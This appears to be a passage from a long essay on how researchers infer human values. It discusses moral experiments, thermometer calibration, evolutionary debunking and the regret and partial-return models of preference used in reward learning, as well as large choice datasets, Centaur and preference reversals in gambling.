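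Suppose that of 100 divorced mothers, 40 think they are worse off, 35 think they are better off and 25 see no difference. A questionnaire that asks only about harms will record the 40 who feel worse off, but no answer to it could reveal a benefit. One that asks about both harms and benefits will also record the 35 who feel better off. The feminists who designed this second questionnaire could instead have found 85 women worse off and 5 better off, a result they would not have welcomed. Their values affected what they asked, but the women's answers could still have proved them wrong.

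Clough explains in *Getting to the Point* that, in Anderson's argument, emotional experience is the evidence for value judgements. A woman may long for a divorce and then find her new life bleak, or dread the divorce and then flourish. Because such feelings can surprise her, they don't just reflect what she already wanted. The philosopher Charles Mills (2006) points out in *Comments on Anderson* that this is bolder than the usual feminist position, because others had argued that researchers can't avoid relying on values, whereas Anderson thinks that values can make research better.

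Her argument works best for the judgement that divorce is bad for the people involved. Even this is a mixed claim, and a study can test it only after someone has decided what counts as being worse off. A man who thinks divorce is wrong because it breaks a vow could accept every result from Stewart's team without changing his mind.

### Telling Alice the truth

Popper and Hänni (2023), in *Moral Experiments*, apply the idea to right and wrong. Your friend Alice asks how she looks in an unfortunate new dress. You usually lie when people ask you this, because that seems morally better to you. This time you do an experiment:

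1. You predict that Alice will be a little hurt, thank you, and change her clothes. You also predict that you will feel you have done something slightly wrong.
2. You tell her the truth.
3. Alice does exactly what you expected, but you don't feel that you did wrong.
4. You become less confident that telling the truth in such cases is wrong.

Since you were right about Alice, you haven't learned anything about her. Popper and Hänni conclude that you have learned something about morality, but you may only have learned something about yourself.

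Again with invented numbers, suppose you began 70% sure that telling her the truth would be wrong. If it is wrong, you think there is an 80% chance you will feel guilty. If it isn't, you put the chance at 30%, since people sometimes feel guilty over nothing. Your odds that it is wrong were 7 to 3. Feeling no guilt multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, which brings them to 2 to 3, so you should now be 40% sure that it is wrong.

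The experiment directly refuted the claim that you would feel you had done wrong. It affected the moral claim only through the 80% and 30% figures, which describe how well your feelings track wrongness and didn't come from the experiment. Someone who thinks guilt is just a product of upbringing would make the two figures equal, so she would not revise her moral view at all. Telling the truth to nine more friends would give you a better idea of how often you feel guilty, but not of how reliable your guilt is as evidence of wrongdoing.

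Popper and Hänni assume that moral intuitions carry some information about morality. They also concede that ten experiments with the same flaw should persuade you much less than ten with independent flaws. For example, if you grew up among people who were casually unkind, you might feel nothing in all ten experiments.

The gap is narrower for someone who thinks morality depends on people's attitudes. Popper and Hänni suggest that he could treat the experiment as a way of finding out what he cares about, and his feelings are certainly relevant to that. But he has closed the gap by adopting a view of what morality is, and telling Alice the truth did not confirm that view.

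Imagining a case may not be a substitute for acting, because a study cited by Popper and Hänni shows that imagined choices are a poor guide to how people will act. Participants chose whether to let five mice receive a shock or divert it to one. Those who believed the mice were real were more likely to divert the shock than those who considered a hypothetical case. The study doesn't show that people judge better when the choice is real, and Popper and Hänni knew of no experiment on whether people learn from facing a real dilemma.

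People who run moral experiments will also sometimes do wrong, because they can learn much about whether an act is wrong only if there is a fair chance that it is. Popper and Hänni think the information is often worth this. In one of their examples, a man is evenly split between two moral theories that disagree about whether he should be vegan, and he would lose 1,000,000 units of value by living by the wrong one. If he tosses a coin, he loses 500,000 units on average. If he takes a class in which he butchers and cooks a chicken, he loses 100 units but learns which theory is correct, so taking the class is better by 499,900 units.

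The arithmetic is correct, but the example depends on the assumption that the class will reveal the truth. A man who feels sick while cutting up a chicken may have discovered that animals matter morally, or that he is squeamish. He might feel just as sick watching life-saving surgery.

### Reactions as evidence about oneself

Some people who work on AI alignment treat interpreting such reactions as ordinary inference. They point out that people often say they thought they wanted something until they got it. People who talk like this seem to have beliefs about their own values and to find that some of those beliefs are mistaken. On this account, the brain learns about its values from reward signals such as pleasure and disgust, the same way it learns about the weather from the sky.

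Suppose someone eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys them, and concludes that she values them. Then she learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted, which is evidence against that conclusion. On reflection, she attributes her disgust to an inborn aversion to insects and partly discounts it.

Statisticians call this "explaining away". Suppose either rain or a sprinkler could have wet a pavement, with a 30% chance of rain and an independent 50% chance that the sprinkler was on. Seeing the wet pavement raises the chance that it rained to about 46%, and learning that the sprinkler was on brings it back down to 30%. The daily smoker who says she wants to quit could reason similarly. A miserable week without cigarettes would no longer seem like evidence that she values smoking once she remembered that nicotine withdrawal would make her miserable anyway.

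One critic saw no need for a hidden value to explain these cases. If you expect something to be excellent and it disappoints you, he argued, you have learned about the thing, not about your values. If you try escamoles and like them, it makes little sense to ask whether you always liked them. A teenager who gives up an ideal may simply have changed, as wine does when it matures.

The proponents answered that people reason *as if* they had real values to discover, and that whether such values exist is a further question. This position is defensible, but it makes explaining away harder to justify. In the pavement example, there is a fact about whether it rained. If there is no corresponding fact about the smoker, it is unclear why her misery should count as a distortion of her values instead of an expression of them. Another commenter argued that two people could disagree about which reactions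 to discount and that no evidence would decide between them. Choosing which reactions to discount therefore requires the same kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say observers need, except that here the smoker is observing herself.

If a friend who knows her tastes can reliably predict which strange foods she will come to like, that is still evidence that she was disposed to like them before she tried them. The critic could accept this but say that being disposed to value something is different from already valuing it.

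The proponents' other answer was that a quantity can be useful even if all possible data would leave it slightly uncertain. Their example was the temperature of a gas, which the speeds of all its particles do not quite determine in the usual statistical model. But that uncertainty is tiny, while people who interpret the smoker's misery differently reach opposite conclusions about what she values.

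### How people learned to measure temperature

The history of thermometers may be a better comparison, because scientists had to improve the measure and the concept together. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang asks how anyone could have checked an early thermometer. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, a scientist would have to compare its height with the true temperature, which would require a thermometer he already trusted.

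Chang answers that scientists progressed in stages. They began with feelings of hot and cold, and accepted instruments that mostly agreed with those feelings. Then they came to trust the instruments over the feelings, for example when the same bowl of water feels cold to one hand and warm to the other. Later they used better instruments to correct the early ones. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration.

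For a long time, scientists had no theory for choosing which liquid to use in a thermometer. Thermometers with different liquids agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water because their makers had calibrated them there, but when a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read about 44. In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that didn't require knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer is reliable, different thermometers of that type should at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass failed this test at high temperatures, and air thermometers did much better. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, based a definition of temperature on the theory of heat engines only after this work, and scientists could then use that definition to correct the air thermometer.

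Researchers could apply Regnault's test to values without settling what values are. If two interviewers use the same method to find out what a smoker would endorse on reflection, and she gives them opposite answers, the method isn't measuring anything stable. The researchers might then change the concept as well as the method, perhaps by distinguishing what she endorses after an hour from what she endorses after a month.

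The comparison is weaker when each method is consistent but the methods disagree with each other. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different numbers, but they put two baths in the same order from colder to hotter. A water thermometer can put two cold baths in the wrong order because water shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C, so scientists had good reason to reject it. In the earlier example of Ada, the exhausted surgeon, and Ben, who thinks he is wasting his life, one scale rated Ada as better off and the other rated Ben as better off, though both scales were reliable and would pass Regnault's test.

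Physicists eventually had a theory they could use to choose between consistent instruments, and they accepted it because it explained so much about heat. A theory of well-being might come to be accepted for the same reason if it explained crises like Mill's better than its rivals did, but none has been yet. Until one is, researchers can use iteration to improve the satisfaction scale and the feelings scale separately, but not to find out which of them measures how well someone's life is going.

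### Where values come from

Facts about where people's values came from might also give them reason to change those values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, introduce this idea with a thought experiment in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

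The premises of an evolutionary debunking argument are that natural selection strongly shaped people's values and that it does not track truths about what is good or right. The conclusion is that those values are unjustified. Local versions target one group of values, such as the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer or that humans matter more than other animals. Global versions target all values. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that there is no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped anyone reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the values that evolution favoured matched those truths.

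The first premise is a matter for biology, but critics say the second depends on a view about what is valuable. Natural selection presumably favoured parents who cared about their children. Whether it misled them depends on whether caring about one's children is good, which biological evidence can't show. Katia Vavova, another philosopher, turned this into a dilemma for global debunkers. If they let people rely on their moral beliefs, people can check the beliefs evolution gave them and find that many look fine. If they don't, nobody has any basis for saying that evolution made those beliefs mistaken.

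A debunker can rightly reply that you don't need to know anything about baobabs to lose confidence after learning about the pill, but you can then look them up in a botany book. Someone who doubts all her moral beliefs at once has nothing comparable to consult. Local arguments are stronger because she can use some of her values to examine the others. If she already thinks that punishment should do some good, learning that her urge to punish evolved to deter rivals may reasonably make her trust it less. Dale and Saad call the standing of debunking arguments "extremely controversial" and think the global ones are arguably the least plausible. Some critics also object that the reasoning would undermine too many other beliefs.

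None of this undermines a description of what someone values. A woman's taste for cake may exist because sugar helped her ancestors survive, but she still likes cake. Dale and Saad make a similar point about etiquette, which nobody can debunk because people's attitudes determine what it is. But learning where a desire came from can change whether someone endorses it. Researchers could tell people how the urge for revenge may have evolved and count how many then disown it. The result would be good evidence about what those people value on reflection, though not about whether revenge is wrong.

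## Whether better predictions of choice settle what people value

When two value models predict different choices, people who disagree about them can record choices and see which model predicts them better. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), for software that learns what people want from the comparisons they make.

Software that learns a reward function from preferences shows a person two short clips of behaviour, called segments, and asks which she prefers. It then searches for the reward function that makes her answers most probable, which requires a choice rule, an assumption about how people choose between segments. In 2022 nearly all researchers assumed that people tend to prefer the segment with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Knox and colleagues thought people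 instead judge a segment by its regret, which is how far its behaviour departs from the best available.

### Two rules for the same comparison

Both rules use the logistic function, logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), to turn a difference between segments A and B into a probability. This is the softmax rule for two options with α set to 1. The partial return rule is

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(return(A) − return(B)),

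and the regret rule is

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret(B) − regret(A)).

The order changes because less regret is better. If chance plays no part in what happens, the regret of a segment is

regret = V\*(start) − [return + V\*(end)],

where V\*(start) is the most reward the agent could still collect from where the segment starts, and V\*(end) is the same for where it ends. Regret is therefore the reward that the agent has lost for good by behaving as it did.

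Suppose a vehicle gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away.

| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V\*(start) | −5 | −5 |
| Return | −2 | −2 |
| V\*(end) | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The two vehicles have equal returns, so the partial return rule gives logistic(0) = 0.5 and predicts that people will split evenly between them. The regret rule gives logistic(4) ≈ 0.98 for the vehicle that approaches the goal, which nearly everyone would presumably choose.

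Knox and colleagues give another example, in which the partial return rule ranks the wrong clip higher. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends just before the crash, so its return is 0. In the other, a car escapes the wall with a scrape and loses a little reward, so partial return ranks it below the car that is about to crash.

When chance is involved, regret compares the best action with the average result of the action taken. A £1 lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning £500 is worth 50p on average, so buying it has a regret of 50p even in a clip where the buyer wins. But the partial return rule would rate the winner's clip very highly. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how they are asked.

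### The delivery van

Knox and colleagues recruited subjects on Mechanical Turk to find out which rule describes people better, and taught them a game. A delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. It earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 if it hits a sheep, and either event ends the game. Each step costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Some squares have a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that costs $1. The subjects practised driving the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. They could also answer "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

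After removing subjects who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They scored each rule by its cross-entropy loss on answers they had not used to fit it. This loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the rule gave to the subject's actual answer, so a lower loss means better predictions.

| Rule | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
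| --- | --- | --- |
| Always guess 0.5 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | about 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | about 57% |

The regret rule predicted better than the other rule, but neither predicted individual answers well. The evidence favoring the regret rule over the other is much stronger than the gap of three percentage points suggests, because it accumulates over many answers. If the 1,812 answers were independent, a gap of 0.05 in average loss would make the data more than 10^30 times as probable under the regret rule. They weren't quite independent, since each subject gave about 36 of them, but allowing for this would be unlikely to reverse the result.

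A separate check supports the same conclusion. Among pairs of clips whose returns differed by a fixed amount, people tended to favour the clip that left the van better placed for the future, with a correlation of at least 0.3. A pure partial return rule does not explain this, because it ignores where the van ends up.

Knox and colleagues had invented the regret rule, and they designed the study without help from any defender of partial return, so it wasn't an adversarial collaboration. They were fairly generous to partial return, though, and collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help software that assumed it. That software had learned so badly from the first batch that the resulting van did worse than one moving at random.

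They also tested what software could learn from the subjects' answers. For each rule, a program inferred a reward function and worked out the best driving policy under it. The researchers scored that policy by the true rewards and counted it as near-optimal if it achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random driving. With about 180 preferences or more, both rules always produced near-optimal driving, although the regret rule nearly always scored a little higher. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret rule produced near-optimal driving more often. It also did better at every dataset size in 100 simulated delivery tasks where artificial subjects followed each rule perfectly.

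So someone who only wanted a competent van, and could afford plenty of comparisons, could have used either rule.

### Why adding a constant defeats partial return

Knox and colleagues also compared the rules mathematically, by asking whether unlimited comparisons would identify a reward function whose best behaviour is the right one. Under the partial return rule, they often would not.

Add a constant c to the reward for every step. The return of a segment with n steps rises by cn, and if both segments have n steps, the difference between them stays the same:

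(return(A) + cn) − (return(B) + cn) = return(A) − return(B).

The rule therefore predicts the same answers as before. In the two-vehicle example, adding 2 to each step changes the reward from −1 to +1. Both returns become 2 and the prediction is still 0.5. But a vehicle that loses 1 for every step should reach its goal as fast as possible, while one that gains 1 for every step should never arrive. Software that assumes partial return can't distinguish the two rewards, however many comparisons people make.

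The constant does no harm in tasks that always last equally long, because it adds the same amount to every course of action. It matters in tasks that end when the agent succeeds or fails, as most errands do. Knox and colleagues used a workaround for their own grids, and partial return did catastrophically badly without it. They suggest the problem may partly explain why researchers so often force tasks to have a fixed length.

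Partial return also fails in two other cases. One is when people answer without any noise. Suppose a safe action always gives 0, and a risky one is equally likely to lose 10 or win some larger prize. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who always prefers the clip with the higher return will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing with either prize, so her answers don't reveal which action is better. Some inconsistency would help, because how often she contradicts herself shows how far apart the outcomes are for her.

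The other case is a segment with only one step. It contains no later rewards, so comparisons don't show how much the person discounts the future. The best-known systems trained on human comparisons in 2022, including ChatGPT, used segments of this length.

The regret rule avoids all three problems. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise. Unlimited comparisons would rank every segment, with the optimal ones at the top. Together, these optimal segments show which actions are best in each situation. If a constant changes the best behaviour, it also changes which segments have zero regret, so people's answers rule it out.

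This proof assumes that people follow the regret rule. It guarantees only that the inferred reward function recommends the right behaviour in the environment where people made their comparisons, so the rewards it assigns could still be wrong.

### What the subjects were told to value

Knox and colleagues could score the two rules only because they already knew the pay-offs. They had taught the subjects that a sheep costs $50 and a coin is worth $1. The experiment therefore tested how known values relate to choices, not what anyone valued.

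The researchers removed anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That was reasonable in this game, because such a subject had either misunderstood the pay-offs or stopped paying attention. In a study of what people really value, removing them would require the normative assumption that nobody could value hitting sheep.

Fixing the values also avoids the problem posed by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because once the experimenter supplies the reward function, behaviour can be evidence for or against a choice rule. Using the regret rule to infer a stranger's values then requires assuming that people apply their own values in the way the subjects applied the van's finances. That assumption may be roughly right for planning a route, but it is much less clear that it holds for the daily smoker who says she wants to quit. To calculate her regret, we would have to know which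 available behaviour is best for her, which is the point in dispute when people disagree about her values.

### What followed

Partial return had worked well in practice for years, which is surprising if it describes people badly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offered an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). If people answer by regret but the software assumes partial return, it learns something close to the "optimal advantage", which is the negative of each action's regret. In the example of the two vehicles, each step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and each step away has one of −2. A vehicle that treats these numbers as rewards will still drive to the goal.

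The software would then choose good routes using the wrong rewards. The person's reward was −1 for every step in any direction, but the software has learned different rewards that happen to produce the same route. If the goal moved to the other side of the grid, a vehicle using the true rewards would still reach it, but one using the learned rewards would keep going to the old place. Even if the goal stays put, small errors can make the learned rewards along a loop add up to more than zero, and the vehicle may then collect the most reward by driving round it forever. Good performance on one task is therefore weak evidence that the software has found what the person values.

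Other researchers adopted the result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates people's answers to save money, but avoids using partial return to do so because the resulting answers don't match human judgements. By May 2026, *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) described partial return and regret as the two mainstream models. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to language models that reason in steps, on the grounds that people judge an unfinished line of reasoning by imagining where it will lead.

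*SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret rule assumes people know the best course of action, which requires them to understand how their environment works. It proposes a rule between partial return and regret. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) instead proposes bootstrapped return, which adds the reward collected in a clip to the reward the person expects afterwards. Her expectation can be wrong. If she mistakenly thinks a bridge is closed, for example, she may dislike a clip in which the van heads for it, even though that is the fastest route. The paper argues that software can still work out her goals despite such mistakes.

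Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues tested people's beliefs about how capable the agent is in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025). A road along a cliff may be the best route for a perfect driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver. They suggested replacing the best available behaviour in the regret rule with the behaviour the person expects from the agent.

In one study, participants compared 15 pairs of clips of a self-driving car. One clip in each pair showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving, and both were legal. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, one had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and one had watched no video. Each group had 46 people after filtering. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed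 significantly from the group that saw no video.

Dandekar and colleagues conclude from these answers that people who saw the crash trusted the car less, whereas the ordinary regret rule would imply that they cared more about safety. The written comments support the explanation of lower trust, since people who had seen the crash described the car's skills less favourably. But watching a crash might also make someone care more about safety, at least for a while. The researchers had not taught these participants any pay-offs, so they had no fixed set of values to check the answers against. By making the task more realistic than the delivery game, they lost the ability to tell a change in beliefs from a change in values.

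### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit a given choice rule, whereas researchers usually change the rule to fit people. They used the delivery game again, with the pay-offs taught in advance, and compared each group with a control group. They taught some people to calculate return or regret, and showed it to others beside each clip. The mildest intervention changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which hints at partial return, and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which hints at regret.

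| What the researchers did | People per group | Answers closer to partial return? | Answers closer to regret? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displayed the return or regret of each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

Most of these groups are tiny, so the weaker results could easily change in a larger study. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think the regret training didn't transfer because calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people. Untrained people's preferences in the new game were also already closer to the regret model than trained people's were to the partial return model, so there was less room for improvement.

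A rule can fit people's choices better while the values inferred through it become worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught one group to calculate partial return, and that group's answers fitted the partial return rule much better than the control group's did. But when software used the rule to learn a reward function, it did worse with the trained group's answers than with the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the failures of identifiability described above. The more closely people follow partial return, the less information their answers contain about where the van should end up.

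The study also changes how to interpret Knox and colleagues' earlier finding that people follow regret more closely than partial return. That result partly depends on how people are asked, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that answers reflect the interface as well as people's preferences. They don't regard their methods as changing anyone's reward function, which is fair for a game with assigned pay-offs. But if people were trained in the same way to compare medical treatments or ways of caring for a parent, it would be much harder to know whether the training had changed their values or just how they expressed them.

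### Thousands of gambles

Knox and colleagues chose between two rules they had written down beforehand. With enough data, researchers can search through a very large number of rules, and studies of gambling have taken this search furthest. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports what was then the largest experiment on risky choice. An earlier paper on the dataset, *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), reports 242,879 judgements on 13,006 pairs of gambles, with an average of 16 people judging each pair.

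*SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests for language models that simulate people, gives a sample question about two machines. Machine A pays $26 with a 95% chance and loses $1 with a 5% chance. Machine B pays $21 with a 95% chance and $23 with a 5% chance. A pays $24.65 on average and B pays $21.10, but B never loses money. Participants received 10% of their winnings as a bonus.

Peterson and colleagues wrote theories of choice in a form that a neural network could adjust, so the data could determine parts that theorists usually specify by hand. They required the results to remain interpretable as psychology. They report that this method recovered well-known theories from the data and found a more accurate one.

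*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) searched for formulas that fit 8,931 of the same problems. It rediscovered expected utility theory, in which people multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. It also rediscovered prospect theory, in which people distort the probabilities as well. Prospect theory was more accurate but more complicated, and the best predictor was more complicated still. Choosing one of the simpler formulas therefore requires a view about how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

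These theories sound as though they describe what people value, but using one to help somebody requires a further decision. Imagine a woman who takes a certain $40 over an even chance of $100. Here are two explanations, with invented figures:

- She cares less about each extra dollar, so that x dollars are worth √x to her. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the $40 is worth about 6.3.
- Every dollar is worth the same to her, but she treats a 50% chance like a 35% one. The gamble is then worth $35 to her, which is less than $40.

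Observing more of her choices can distinguish these explanations. If she must choose between $75 and a 90% chance of $100, the square-root explanation predicts that she will gamble, because 0.9 × 10 = 9 and √75 ≈ 8.7. If she treats a 90% chance like a 70% one, she will take the $75. Large datasets are good for making this kind of progress.

Suppose the evidence favours a model in which she distorts probabilities. An adviser who chooses for her still has to work out why she does. If she misjudges how likely she is to win, he should take the original gamble, because it is worth $50 on average. If she gives a chance of winning less weight because she hates going home with nothing, he should take the $40. Her choices between gambles could be the same in both cases, so he would need other evidence, such as her own account.

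*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes a language model that learned to predict choices from this dataset while writing out its reasoning, and lists the psychological mechanisms the model mentioned most often. "Gambling Fallacy" and "Anchoring Bias" are names for mistakes, but "Variety Seeking" sounds more like a taste. The list also contains both "Risk-Seeking" and "Uncertainty Aversion". An adviser has to separate the tastes from the mistakes, but the model can predict choices without doing so.

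Participants in the gambling experiment were also given a goal, which the question in *SimBench* states as "maximizing the amount of dollars received". As in the delivery game, this makes their choices easier to interpret, but the results mainly show how people pursue money when asked to.

### Forty million moral decisions

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, showed people a driverless car that was about to kill one of two groups and asked which group it should spare. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), describe it as the largest study of moral reasoning ever conducted, with roughly forty million decisions from over two hundred countries.

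With so much data, researchers struggle to know what to look for. The dilemmas vary in many ways, such as how many people are in danger and how old they are. Agrawal and colleagues calculate that a naive description of the dataset includes more than 11,000 three-way interactions between such factors, too many for anyone to think of a reason for each.

In scientific regret minimization, a researcher trains a flexible machine learning model to predict people's decisions as well as possible, even if nobody can understand how it does so. She also writes a simple model that people can understand, then looks for dilemmas where the two models' predictions differ most. These differences are more informative than the simple model's largest errors, because some of those errors are noise that no model could have predicted. If the simple model only counts lives, for example, the largest differences might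 involve pedestrians crossing against a red light. She would then add that factor to the simple model and repeat the process.

The flexible model shows how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and the simple model describes what people seem to be responding to. Using both is a good way to build a model of moral judgements, and researchers with rival models could use the same method to find the dilemmas on which their predictions differ.

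But a model that predicts choices better isn't necessarily closer to what people value on reflection. Suppose that including the pedestrians' sex makes the predictions more accurate. The researcher should then include it, because it affects people's decisions. Many of the people who made those decisions might be embarrassed to learn this and say that a car should ignore sex. If "values" means what people would endorse after thinking about it, the more accurate model of their decisions would be a less accurate model of their values.

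### Centaur and its critics

The most ambitious predictor of human choices so far is Centaur, a large neural network of the type used in chatbots. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presented it as a "foundation model of human cognition". It was trained on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological tasks. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) reports that it predicted behaviour better than every model specialised for a single task.

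That is impressive because each specialised model reflected years of thought about one kind of decision. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) found a result similar to Centaur's in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games, and a neural network predicted them more accurately than the leading theories of strategic behaviour.

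Binz and colleagues originally called Centaur the first truly unified model of human cognition, then moderated the claim when they published the work in 2025. Orr and colleagues object even to the moderated claim. They think Centaur leads away from a unified theory of the mind and towards a unified model of "behavior sans cognition", because a system can learn to imitate what people do without working as they do.

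*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) offers some evidence for a similar criticism. It confirms that Centaur is an excellent predictor, but finds that Llama Maverick, a general-purpose language model from Meta, predicts almost as well, with no statistically significant difference between them (p ≈ 0.095). This doesn't prove that the two are equally good, but it suggests that anyone who sees Centaur's accuracy as evidence that it works like a human mind should be almost as willing to say the same of Llama Maverick, which few of them would want to do.

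Prediction is still a demanding test, and a theory of the mind that predicts worse than a neural network is missing something. Psychologists therefore have good reason to use Centaur to find gaps in their theories, although this doesn't make Centaur a theory of what anyone values.

### What a predictor leaves out

The best predictor of a person's choices can serve as the best model of her values if the goal is only to forecast what she will do. Acting on her behalf also requires knowing which of her choices were mistakes, and an accurate predictor reproduces those mistakes along with her other choices. For example, the most accurate predictor in Shah and colleagues' experiment on learning biases recovered almost none of the agent's rewards.

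A value model should also predict how a person's choices would change if their values changed. In the delivery game, suppose the van's owner starts losing $5 instead of $1 at each roadblock. With separate descriptions of the pay-offs and the choice rule, a researcher can change one number and work out which clips the subjects will now prefer. A predictor fitted only to the old comparisons has no such number to change, so it needs new data. Researchers could test this difference by fitting several models to one set of pay-offs and scoring them on another. Such a test would favour models that separate values from the choice rule, but it would still need an experimenter who had set the pay-offs and so knew what had changed.

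Accurate choice rules remain very useful to people who have agreed on what they are looking for. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damages inferences about rewards far more than the irrationality itself does. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. Software that assumes she considered both will infer that the nearby reward is worth almost as much to her as the larger one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that being wrong about a person's options can be just as misleading. If a shopper buys peanuts because the shop has nothing else, a robot whose model includes other options will overestimate how much she likes them. In the most extreme case, such a robot would infer the opposite of her true rewards.

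*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) constructs cases in which a tiny error in the model of how people choose leads to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards. Under assumptions that Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, however, the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model, so better models of choice would lead to better estimates of what people want. This is probably the best argument for continuing to improve predictions. But Hong and Bhatia measure error against a true reward function, so their result can't help people who disagree about what that function is.

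## What to do when choices, reports and feelings disagree

A better model of choice is little help when a person's choices conflict with the prices she names or how she feels. Someone then has to decide which of these to believe. Researchers have studied such conflicts in experiments, and the results on gambling, pain and income show how much experiments can help.

### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

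Imagine a choice between two bets:

- The safe bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points and 1 chance in 36 of losing 100.
- The risky bet has 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points and 25 chances in 36 of losing 150.

A safe bet and a risky bet can be worth almost the same on average, such as 386 points for the safe one and 385 for the risky one. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave students pairs of bets like this. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later put a price on each bet separately. If both answers depend on the same underlying values, as utility theory assumes, students should also put the higher price on the bet they chose.

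In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose the safe bet over the risky one all three times. He then priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, but the risky one at 500, 650 and finally 550. Anyone who acted on all of these answers could keep losing points. The experimenter would sell the student the risky bet for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buy the safe bet back for 400. He would again own no bets, but have 150 fewer points.

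Choosing the safe bet but pricing the risky one higher is called a preference reversal. The table shows this pattern and its opposite as shares of all answers in three experiments.

| Experiment | People | Chose safe, priced risky higher | Chose risky, priced safe higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 27.1% | 12.7% |
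| Selling prices, real payments | 14 | 32.1% | 4.8% |

In the experiment with real payments, students had good reason to price the bets honestly. After a student named his price, a roulette wheel generated an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for that amount. Otherwise, he played it. A student who thought a bet was worth 400 points but asked for 600 could therefore miss an offer of 500.

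Carelessness alone can't explain these results. Suppose a student truly ranks the safe bet higher with probability p, and sometimes gives the wrong answer when choosing or pricing. Under this model, the proportions of the four possible combinations of answers determine p(1 − p), whatever the error rates are. This product can't exceed 0.25, but all three experiments required a higher value.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price bets differently from how they choose between them. When someone prices an attractive bet, she starts with the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, usually not far enough. When she chooses, she has no such starting point. In the first experiment, students asked for $3.56 more than the risky bets were worth on average, but 7 cents less than the safe bets were worth. The second experiment used 49 pairs of bets. Differences in the amount to win affected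 students' prices but not their choices, while differences in the amount to lose affected their choices but not their prices.

The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, then described experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed more than a dozen possible explanations for the reversals, such as that subjects had too little reason to think carefully, or distrusted psychologists because of their reputation for deceiving people. But the reversals persisted when economists ran the experiments and paid subjects according to their answers. When subjects chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the risky bet 56% of the time if their answers had no effect on their pay, and 70% of the time if they did, though the increase may depend on how one measures reversals.

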